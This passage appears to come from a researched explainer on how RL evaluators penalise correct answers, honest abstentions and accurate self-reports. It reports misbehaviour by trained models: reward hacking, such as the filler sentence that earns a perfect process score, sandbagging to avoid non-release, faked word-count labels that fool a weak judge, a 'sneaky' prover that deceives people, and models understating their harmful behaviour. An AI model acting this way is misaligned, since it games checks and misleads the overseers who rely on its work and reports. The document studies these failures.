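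*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentAuditor, which finds the step where the models' reasoning diverges and has a language model judge the competing next steps. When the majority was wrong and a minority was right, AgentAuditor recovered the right answer in 65.35% of cases on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and in 81.82% on problems from the AMC, a student math contest. Those rates don't count the correct majorities it overturned. Its overall gain over majority voting averaged about 3.2 points, so it recovered more answers than it lost.

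### Adding a little outside evidence

Majority-vote training cannot detect a shared mistake, because the same model produces both the answers and the labels. Even an unreliable outside check can help. Liao and colleagues had a second language model turn each solution into a short Python program that recalculates the answer. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, the solution counts as several votes.

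Suppose a wrong answer gets 30 of 64 votes and the right one gets 12. If six of the solutions with the right answer pass the check, none with the wrong answer do, and each passing solution counts as five votes, the right answer wins by 36 votes to 30.

This beat plain majority training in all 15 combinations of model and test. On AIME 2024, for example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% instead of 15.8%. But Gupta and Joshi report that only 25% to 39% of the solutions that passed the check were correct. The check can still be useful on hard problems, where a solution picked at random is even less likely to be right. Counting only the solutions that passed worked less well, because the check also rejected many correct ones.

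The benefit was much larger on logic puzzles, where an exact solver did the checking. Plain majority training lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training with the solver raised it to 78.5%. But when the checker was a very weak model with half a billion parameters, average accuracy was 14.3%, below the 15.7% from plain majority training. That model often copied the answer from the solution and wrote a program that just printed it.

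*JURY-RL* (2026) uses a stricter check. Responses that match the majority answer earn the usual reward only if the proof checker Lean verifies that answer. Gupta and Joshi report that one model trained this way averaged 35.40% across nine tests, compared with 35.56% for training with correct answer keys. The method discards any majority answer that Lean can't verify, which stops most wrong majorities from earning a reward. But Lean never checks the minority's answer, so a correct one doesn't earn the full reward either.

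Developers can also get true labels for some problems and use majority labels for the rest, as Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. According to Gupta and Joshi, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the method selected which problems to label, but not when they were chosen at random.

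## Correct reasoning that looks wrong

Developers who grade with answer keys or majority votes check only the final answer, so a model can reach it in any way. Developers sometimes also grade the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A correct answer can then lose reward because its reasoning looks strange to the evaluator.

### Reasoning in two languages

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by applying RLVR directly to a base model, rewarding only right answers and a fixed layout. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this caused a "slight degradation" in performance, which the company accepted because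 people prefer readable reasoning.

DeepSeek adds the language reward to the other rewards. Suppose a model gives eight correct answers to a problem, seven with reasoning entirely in English and one with reasoning that is 90% English. The seven each get a reward of 2 (1 for accuracy and 1 for language), and the eighth gets 1.9. Under GRPO, the eighth then has an advantage of −2.65. A correct answer would get the same advantage if a checker wrongly rejected it and accepted the other seven. The advantage would still be −2.65 if the reasoning were 99% English, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The effect is much smaller on problems the model often gets wrong. If four of the eight answers were wrong but entirely in English, the mixed-language answer would get +0.84 and the other correct ones +1.05.

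Whether this loses anything useful depends on whether the mixing helps the model or is only a by-product of training. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) first looked at when mixing appears. Given the MATH-500 problems in Chinese, the base model Qwen2.5-32B switched languages on 14.8% of them. The version trained with SFT and RLHF switched on 8.8%, and QwQ-32B-Preview, a related model trained with RLVR, switched on 77.4%. DeepSeek's models don't fit the pattern as well. R1 switched on 27.1% of problems and R1-Zero on only 10.9%, although only R1 was trained with the language reward. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they always took the model's most probable next token.

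Li and colleagues then prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from writing any English when it answered Chinese problems, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 points. But the same restriction raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from China's college entrance exam. They also trained a small classifier to predict which language switches would help, and using it to guide the model raised accuracy by 2.92 points.

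Some of the language switches have an obvious use. The English word "undefined" is less ambiguous in mathematics than its Chinese equivalents, and the model can write it with one token instead of two. Other switches look more like a sign of trouble, because the model sometimes changed language completely when it got stuck, and often still failed to solve the problem.

The 5.6-point loss doesn't prove that mixing itself helps, because the restriction also took away English, which may be the model's better language for those problems. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) give some support to this explanation in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*. In their study of 15 languages, forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script improved accuracy, and the mix of scripts in the reasoning closely matched the mix in the models' internal representations. So mixing may largely reflect which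 languages a model handles best. If so, a one-language rule would mainly reduce accuracy when it imposes a weaker language.

A bilingual reader can follow reasoning that mixes English and Chinese. But if a model developed a private shorthand, no reader could tell a valid abbreviation from nonsense, and an evaluator could check only the final answer.

### Scoring each step

A **process reward model** scores each step of a solution, whereas an ordinary reward model scores the whole response. Scoring each step can show where a solution went wrong, but it also creates many more chances to reject something valid. Suppose a process reward model wrongly rejects 3% of valid steps, independently of one another, and a solution fails if any of its steps is rejected. A correct 20-step solution then has a 46% chance of failing.

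In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a step is written affects the score such models give. They altered solutions to math problems and measured the change in the scores, which range from 0 to 1. One alteration reordered the statements within a step, for example by giving the total number of apples before explaining where they came from.

| Change | Qwen model | Skywork model |
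|---|---|---|
| Rewording the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Reordering statements within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Adding an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Changing the numbers in the question but not the solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |

*Average change in score. Both models have 7 billion parameters.*

The first two changes leave the reasoning valid, and they barely affected either model's scores. This is fairly good evidence that an unfamiliar order alone doesn't get a correct solution rejected. But it covers only the order within a step, so a model that scores each step by what came before it could still misjudge a solution that proves things in an unusual sequence or starts from the end.

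Wording mattered much more when Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on AIME problems, using scores from a smaller Skywork model as the only reward. The reward climbed above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded about 4%. They then reworded the trained model's solutions to a new set of problems without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
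| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the reward by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. The rest presumably didn't come from better mathematics either, since so few answers were right. The contrast with the first table may be partly due to the size of the Skywork model, which had 1.5 billion parameters here.

This experiment is mainly about false acceptance, since nearly all the highly rewarded solutions were wrong. But a process reward model that favors certain phrasing will also give a correct solution a lower score for lacking it. Because GRPO compares solutions with one another, training can then discourage the correct solution. This study doesn't establish how often that happens, because the trained model produced so few correct solutions.

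When Tiwari and colleagues used the Qwen model as the reward instead, the model being trained ended up writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistakes, so it earned a perfect score, while accuracy fell to zero. An evaluator that looks only for wrong steps rewards a model for avoiding any step that might look wrong, including unusual steps that a hard problem may need. DeepSeek used no learned reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit them.

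### When the verifier can't solve the problem

An evaluator without an answer key has to follow a solution's method to judge it, while a checker with the key can accept a solution that uses an unexpected method. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models grade one another's solutions to math, knowledge and logic problems without seeing the answers. They ranked the problems by how often the 15 models solved them. Gupta and Joshi report that, in this study, a verifier rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

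The verifiers seem to have rejected more correct solutions on harder problems mainly because they often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were grading. On a hard problem, the verifier's own answer is more likely to be wrong, which leads it to reject a correct one. Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-4o's false rejections on hard problems and found this mistake in 39.1% of them. Two models that reasoned at length before giving a verdict also recognized fewer correct solutions as the problems got harder.

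This way of checking can do worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct response, and it accepts a wrong response whenever both picked the same wrong option, which happens half the time if the picks are random. Its accuracy is then 0% on correct responses and 50% on wrong ones, or 25% on average.

The 49.0% figure shows that false rejections cluster on hard problems, but it doesn't show a bias against unusual methods, because the study didn't classify solutions by method. When the verifier's own solution had no mistake, some of the false rejections may have involved valid arguments that it couldn't follow. Others may have been justified, because the researchers counted any response with the right final answer as correct, and some right answers to hard multiple-choice questions are lucky guesses.

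The clustering matters for training because correct answers to hard problems are already scarce. The verifier may also reward wrong answers. In math, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions written by the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B, whose mistakes were more coherent. A verifier that rejected 49% of correct solutions and accepted 83% of wrong ones would have a J of −0.32, so training on its verdicts would favor wrong answers. However, these two rates come from different sets of responses, and Zhou and colleagues didn't train a model on the verdicts.

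### What readability costs

The most practical argument for penalizing strange reasoning is that people can't check reasoning they can't read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on grade-school math problems only to get the right answer. It became accurate, but people had trouble judging its solutions in a limited time.

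Their remedy was a game between two models. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger prover is rewarded for writing solutions that convince the verifier, correct ones in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. The researchers then retrain the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeat the process. In the idealized version of the game, a helpful prover always earns more for a correct solution than for a wrong one, however odd the correct one looks, so convincingness only affects the ranking of equally correct solutions.

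Over the rounds of training, people became better at judging the helpful solutions, although only the small verifier had taken part in the training. They also became worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the training also produced a model that was better at deceiving them. The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and about 80% for the other model.

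Kim and Lee avoid most of this cost by splitting the work. One model learns only to solve problems, and a second learns to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier can check, while keeping the same final answer. The solver got 57.0% of a set of grade-school problems right, and the rewritten solutions got 56.9%. A single model trained with a method like the 2024 one got 22.3%. (Kim and Lee note that this model had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the gap.)

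This approach is promising because developers wouldn't have to penalize the solver for strange but correct reasoning. Kim and Lee saw the rewritten solutions become shorter and better structured, but didn't test whether people find them easier to check. A rewritten solution may also differ from the reasoning that produced the answer. This matters a great deal to someone who reads the reasoning to find out how the model works, but little to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, since they can check the new argument.

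### Right answers from wrong steps

The other argument for grading the reasoning is that a right answer can rest on invalid steps. Gupta and Joshi point out that rewarding such an answer is a false acceptance if the developer wants valid reasoning as well as right answers.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) argues that training on final answers alone favors sound reasoning on average. The proof assumes that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 40% of a model's solutions are sound, and 90% of those reach the right answer, while only 30% of the flawed ones do. Out of 100 solutions, 36 are sound and right, and 18 are flawed but right. With GRPO, sound solutions get an average advantage of +0.72 and flawed ones get −0.48, so training makes sound reasoning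 more common.

However, the average obscures the fact that each of the 18 flawed solutions that reached the right answer by luck gets +0.92, the same as a sound one. A judge that read the reasoning could withhold that reward. But if it caught all 18 and also rejected sound solutions at the 49.0% rate from the hardest problems, it would wrongly reject about 18 of the 36 sound ones. Grading the reasoning is therefore most useful where the judge can reliably follow it, and most harmful on problems near the limit of what the judge can solve. The proof's assumption can also fail, for instance on a problem where a faulty shortcut reliably gives the right number.

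Wen, Liu and colleagues also tested the idea by counting a solution as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were right. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model did better after RLVR than before, whether it had one attempt at each problem or up to 1,024. When only the answers counted, the base model caught up after enough attempts, a result relevant to the debate about what RLVR adds. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning. The researchers checked its reliability by hand, but if it tends to reject valid arguments it can't follow, the measure will undercount them.

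Developers can also limit how much of the text they grade. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model scored only R1's final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, while its safety reward model scored the whole response. The language reward still applied to the reasoning.

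## Honest reports that look like malfunction

Sometimes the right answer is that the question can't be answered. If someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't say what the dog weighs, the model should ask for the weight. A model trained only on problems with answer keys gets no practice at this and learns that declining to answer is never rewarded.

### Why an answer key never rewards "I don't know"

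RLVR needs known answers, so developers usually train only on problems that have them. Suppose a model tries a hard problem eight times and gives two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". Under GRPO, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and the other six responses get −0.58. "I don't know" therefore gets the same penalty as a wrong answer, while a guess has some chance of being right.

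When a problem has an answer, a checker is right to mark "I don't know" as wrong. The harm occurs when the model also stops saying "I don't know" on other questions, where declining would have been correct. Training can therefore remove a correct behavior even if no evaluator ever saw an example of it.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this loss in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They took about 40,000 competition math problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of them unsolvable in one of five ways, such as deleting a necessary fact or making a condition vague. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers beginning with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. Without the words "beginning with 1", the numbers could be 1 to 69 with 7 erased or 27 to 44 with 37 erased. A model trained in the ordinary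 way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

In every question, the researchers told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. After ordinary training, four models almost never gave that reply to unanswerable problems. The researchers then repeated the training, but replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only "I don't know" on those.

| Model | Unanswerable problems declined | Accuracy on answerable problems |
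|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

*Ordinary training → training with 10% unanswerable problems. Accuracy is the simple average of five math tests.*

Three of the four models recovered, but each lost 2 to 4 points of average accuracy. The smallest model barely changed until 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. Larger shares can reduce accuracy further. When half the problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

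The rates near zero make the original loss look bigger than it was, since these models seldom declined to answer even before training, when their average rates were between 0% and 20%. In the clearest example Shi and colleagues give, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate fell from 30% to 8% on a set of unanswerable word problems.

The recovery may also include some needless refusals. After the mixed training, the same model declined 99% of a set of factual questions that have no known answer, although it had practiced only on math. It could have learned to recognize what can't be known, but it could also have started to decline factual questions it could answer. The five accuracy tests didn't check for this because they were all math.

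Labeling problems as unanswerable can also lead training to reject correct work. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had rewritten and judged about 87% to be properly unanswerable. Some of the rest presumably still had answers, and training on those would reward giving up and reject correct solutions.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) goes well beyond math. It covers 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some that have false premises, concern recent events or depend on personal opinion. Any response that avoided a definite answer counted as an abstention, including requests for more information. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing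 doubt in their reasoning.

Those two models learned to reason by imitating worked examples, so the 24% doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR. Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison of the saved stages of Tülu 3 isolates that effect better. Overall, post-training made the model abstain more often when it should, except on questions that lacked necessary context. The final RLVR stage, however, reduced abstention.

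### What the model can still detect

A model that stops saying "I don't know" may still be able to tell that information is missing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models on 1,000 of Shi and colleagues' unanswerable problems. When the models failed to abstain, they either made up the missing facts or kept reasoning until they ran out of space. The researchers interrupted these failed attempts at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of space, it could correctly abstain when interrupted.

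This test is lenient because a long chain of reasoning offers many stopping points. Liu and colleagues also asked the models to explain why the question was unanswerable, but that prompt gives away the answer. Their other test avoids both problems by using simple classifiers trained on the models' **activations**, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. By the end of the reasoning, most of the classifiers correctly distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems more than 80% of the time.

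Liu and colleagues then used such signals to decide when to encourage a model to abstain, without retraining it. One 8-billion-parameter model's abstention rate on unanswerable problems rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 62.0% to 60.9%. The model evidently still had much of the ability to recognize unanswerable problems but wasn't acting on it.

### Paying for a useful refusal

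A bare "I don't know" doesn't help the person with the dog very much. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to say what is missing as well. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3, and correctly identifying the problem earns another 0.7. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1. (Every response can also earn a point for correct formatting.)

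| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined with the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Trained with no penalty for needless refusals | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Full method | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

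Liang and colleagues conclude that the method preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the starting model. But the trained model scores about 10 points lower on them than a version given the same training without the unanswerable questions. Part of that gap comes from lucky guesses by the second version, which almost never declined to answer. When the full model answered an answerable question, it was right 71.9% of the time, against about 68% for the second version.

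Because of the −1 penalty, a model that can't solve a solvable problem scores better by guessing wrongly than by admitting that it doesn't know. So although the method rewards honest reports about flaws in the question, it punishes honest reports about the model's own limits. Removing the penalty fixed this, but the model then declined more than a third of the questions it should have answered.

The reward for a good reason also depends on a small language model, which compares the stated reason with a reference written by another model. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such judges may not recognize every valid explanation.

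A September 2026 study tackled the reasoning that follows once a model has spotted the gap. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing. The researchers' reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*,

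where *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning and *k* is the first one that identifies missing information. If a model finds the gap in sentence 5, reasons for 20 sentences and then correctly abstains, it earns 0.625. If it stops after sentence 6, it earns about 0.92.

Across four models, abstention improved by 14.7% on average and reasoning became 44% shorter, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. With a plain length penalty, that accuracy fell by about 9 points.

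But the gain in abstention doesn't seem to come mainly from the shorter reasoning. When Tsvilodub and colleagues trained the models on the same questions with a reward for correctness alone, abstention also improved, although the reasoning stayed nearly as long as before. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and every version of the reward gave credit for declining them, which is the same remedy Shi and colleagues used.

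The formula can also penalize a model for rereading that leads it to the right answer. The model's early reasoning may suggest that a fact is missing before it rereads the question and finds it, and the judge may flag that first suspicion. The small fall in accuracy suggests that this did little damage in these tests.

### Reports about the model's own state

A model's report about what is happening inside it is much harder to check than whether a math problem leaves out a number. Models learn from text full of people describing their thoughts, so they can produce similar descriptions whether or not anything inside them matches. Evaluators therefore have good reason to treat these reports as errors, and no easy way to notice when one is accurate.

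**Concept injection** lets researchers check one kind of report, because they create the internal state themselves and so know the right answer. Lindsey (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

1. Record the model's activations when someone asks it to talk about a word, such as "bread".
2. Subtract the average activations for many other words. What remains is a pattern that roughly represents bread.
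3. Tell the model that researchers may inject a thought, and add the pattern to its activations while asking whether it detects one.
4. Ask the same question on control trials, with nothing added.

A response counts as a success only if the model says it detects something before it names the word. Otherwise, the model could notice that it was writing about bread and infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best settings, and it never reported an injection in 100 control trials without one. Injecting the patterns also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

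In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the pattern for "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The pattern had clearly affected the response, but the model denied detecting it. Lindsey suggests that a tendency to refuse may sometimes mask detection. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did better. But some of those versions also reported injections on control trials, where nothing had been injected.

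*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests the masking idea in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. Earlier work had found a **refusal direction**, a pattern in a model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing it makes the model much less likely to refuse. The researchers removed it from Gemma and repeated the injection test.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Injections detected | False alarms | Accuracy if half the trials have an injection |
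|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40% | 42.3% | about 49% |
| Chat model | 10.8% | 0% | about 55% |
| Chat model without the refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% | about 78% |

Something the chat model learned in post-training was evidently stopping it from reporting injections it could detect. Removing a random direction of equal size didn't have the same effect. The researchers used a fairly weak injection because the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths. At twice that strength, the unaltered chat model detected about 38% of injections, still without false alarms, so the suppression matters most when the injection is weak.

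Whether a 7.3% false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on how common injections are. If half of all trials have an injection, about 90% of the altered model's reports are true. If only one in 100 does, about 8% are true, and the cautious chat model is far more useful. An evaluator who penalized every report in that case would be right most of the time but would also penalize the accurate ones.

In the first row of the table, the base model said yes about as often when nothing had been injected as when something had, so post-training can't simply have silenced an existing ability. Among the saved stages of OLMo 3.1 32B, neither the base model nor the SFT model could tell the two kinds of trial apart. The ability first appeared after DPO, when false alarms fell to nearly zero and some true detections remained.

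The researchers then repeated the DPO step themselves with 5,000 pairs of answers, which raised the detection rate to 14.4 percentage points above the false alarm rate. When they fine-tuned the model on only the preferred answers, false alarms still exceeded detections. Randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers removed nearly all of the benefit. So the model needed the contrast between better and worse answers. The subject of the pairs mattered much less, since pairs about code or science alone produced some of the effect.

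Post-training both built the ability and suppressed its use, but the evidence for these two effects is strongest in different models. OLMo shows most clearly when the ability appears, but removing the refusal direction helped it least. Removing it helped Gemma most, but there the researchers' own DPO training recreated only a small part of the chat model's ability.

The refusal direction affects many behaviors, so removing it doesn't prove that the model had learned to deny internal states specifically. A second experiment comes closer to showing this. The researchers trained five chat models on about 1,000 pairs of answers. The preferred answer said that the model had something that played the role of thoughts or feelings, and the rejected one said that an AI has nothing of the kind. All five models then detected weak injections better, with false alarms still close to zero. Training the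 models to sound emotional mostly raised false alarms, and training them to sound tentative had no effect. This is fairly good evidence that a habit of denial hides true reports, but it comes from altering finished models and doesn't show whether any developer taught the denial on purpose.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They injected an activation pattern while the model processed an earlier part of a conversation, then removed it before asking whether the model detected an injection. The probability of a "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. When they translated the model's intermediate layers into word probabilities, "yes" was close to 100% on injection trials in some layers near the end, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. After the model had read a document explaining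 how such detection could work, it said yes 39.9% of the time with an injection and 0.8% without.

A prompt can also make reports less accurate. The same document lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. In the Qwen model, injection also changed the answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so part of the effect may be general uncertainty.

These experiments show that a model can sometimes report a pattern that researchers planted, but not that it is conscious or has feelings. Lindsey warns that the vivid details around a correct report may be invented. If a model says that an injected thought feels intrusive, the researcher can confirm the injection but cannot check the feeling. For the same reason, nobody can tell whether training that discourages a model from claiming feelings removes true reports or false ones.

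A model that detects an injection may still not know how it behaves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) described situations to models and asked what they would do. The correlation between their predictions and their actual behavior was only 0.04, and they understated their harmful behavior. Asking a model about AI assistants in general predicted its behavior better than asking it about itself.

### Rewarding an honest account separately

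A model that reports its own rule-breaking to the evaluator who grades its work will usually lose reward for it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this. After the model's main answer, a message prompts it for a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore earn reward for admitting it without losing any reward it got by cheating.

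OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, the chance that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. As OpenAI words it, that is a share of all responses, so the model must have failed to confess a larger share of its violations. If it had broken instructions in 20% of its responses, for example, it would have hidden or missed 22% of its violations.

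In the most informative experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge to score both the model's main answers and its confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whatever their real length. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the main answers, but the confessions became more honest, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

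Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that models confess honestly because telling the truth is easier than inventing a convincing lie. A model that has faked its word counts can point to a sentence with the wrong number of words, and even a poor judge can check one sentence. If a false denial would fool the judge half the time, honesty earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time.

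That condition depends on how often the judge wrongly rejects true admissions. Suppose it accepts only 40% of them, perhaps because the model admits to something the judge can't follow. Denial then earns more reward, so training would teach the model to deny. This is more likely with subtle misbehavior than with miscounted words, because checking a claim that nothing went wrong can be as hard as checking the original answer.

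Training mostly changed how clearly the model admitted misbehavior. Barak and colleagues found that it became more likely to list the behavior as a failure to meet an objective, where before it had often said only that it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model learns that OpenAI won't release it if it scores above 50%, which gives it an incentive to answer badly on purpose. After training, it often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why, and the judge marked those confessions as failures. Barak and colleagues call most of these cases borderline.

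According to OpenAI, most missed confessions happened because the model was confused by ambiguous instructions or didn't realize it had made a mistake. Rewarding honesty can't fix that, because a model can be sincere and still be wrong. Barak and colleagues add that the fixed format may miss problems nobody thought to ask about.

Confessions can also be false. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four traits that nobody had trained into it, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. One of the traits was inventing citations, which language models sometimes do without special training, so a few of these "false" confessions may have been accurate.

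*Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that confession training changes the same weights the model uses for ordinary work, so it could affect the main answers. Its own method trains honest reporting into a small set of extra weights that stays off while the model writes its main answer. Neither method changes what the main answer is rewarded for. If the answer key rewards a guess but never "I don't know", training still encourages the model to guess, and a user who sees only the main answer will miss the admission that follows.

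## How post-training narrows the range of answers

When training removes a correct answer that nobody expected, the developers usually don't know the model could ever give it. But they can ask the model the same question many times before and after training and measure how much its answers vary. The answers usually vary less after training. That doesn't prove the model has lost anything useful, because the missing answers may have been wrong ones, which training is supposed to remove.

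### Early reports of mode collapse

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post by janus, compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When janus asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favoring 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. When janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer to the question. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely, changed little at 1.4 and produced nonsense at 1.9.

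Janus blamed RLHF, but later added a correction because several sources had said OpenAI didn't use it on that model. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, explains that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, which is a form of SFT. The reply also tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that the preference for 97 was gone. Across four prompts, it found no consistent difference between the base model and the trained ones.

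The reply measured how evenly a model spreads its probability across the possible values of a single number. A commenter objected that this measure can miss repetition in longer texts, and pointed to an anecdote in *Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Each word of such a story might be hard to predict even though the ending never changes. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* later measured the variety of single words and of whole outputs separately, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently.

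Post-trained models can produce random numbers that look more varied than they are. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports that when these models write a whole sequence of random numbers, they use each number about equally often but rarely repeat one within a sequence. Ten truly random whole numbers from 0 to 10 would include a repeat more than 99.8% of the time.

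*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) makes a more controlled comparison, between a model trained with SFT to summarize Reddit posts and the same model after further training with RLHF. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After RLHF, the summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning, but they contradicted one another about as often as before. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. GPT-4 judged the summaries written after RLHF to be better.

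Kirk and colleagues then tried a heavier KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the starting model. In theory, this should bring variety back toward the SFT model's level, but the summaries became worse and less varied. In practice, training can evidently end up some way from the optimum the theory describes.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that many families of models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. In its best-known example, it reported that answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for those clusters in several ways, including labeling what each metaphor compares time to, and didn't find them. They also criticized the original study for using answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, since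 any two metaphors about time will be more alike than a metaphor and a recipe. They still found some sameness, but they attribute much of what the original study had counted to the shared prompt, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

### Three routes from one base model

Most of these studies compare finished models, so they can't show which stage of training narrowed the range of answers. Karouzos and colleagues could identify the stage because the developers of Olmo 3 released the model at every stage. They followed three training routes from the same 7-billion-parameter base model.

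- **Think** learns from about 2.3 million worked answers written by two other models (SFT), then goes through DPO and RLVR.
- **Instruct** starts from the model that Think's SFT stage produced. Developers fine-tuned it again on about 2.2 million direct answers from a wider range of sources, then applied DPO and RLVR.
- **RL-Zero** applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model, with no SFT or DPO. It comes in six versions with different rewards.

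Karouzos and colleagues gave the models 15 tasks, which included summarizing, programming, math and other reasoning, following instructions, writing stories, and answering questions on which people's values differ. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and ignored any reasoning that came before the answer. They measured variety in four ways, which can give sharply different results, as they did for story writing.

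| Measure | What it compares | Base | Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct phrases | Runs of one to five words | 0.23 | 0.80 |
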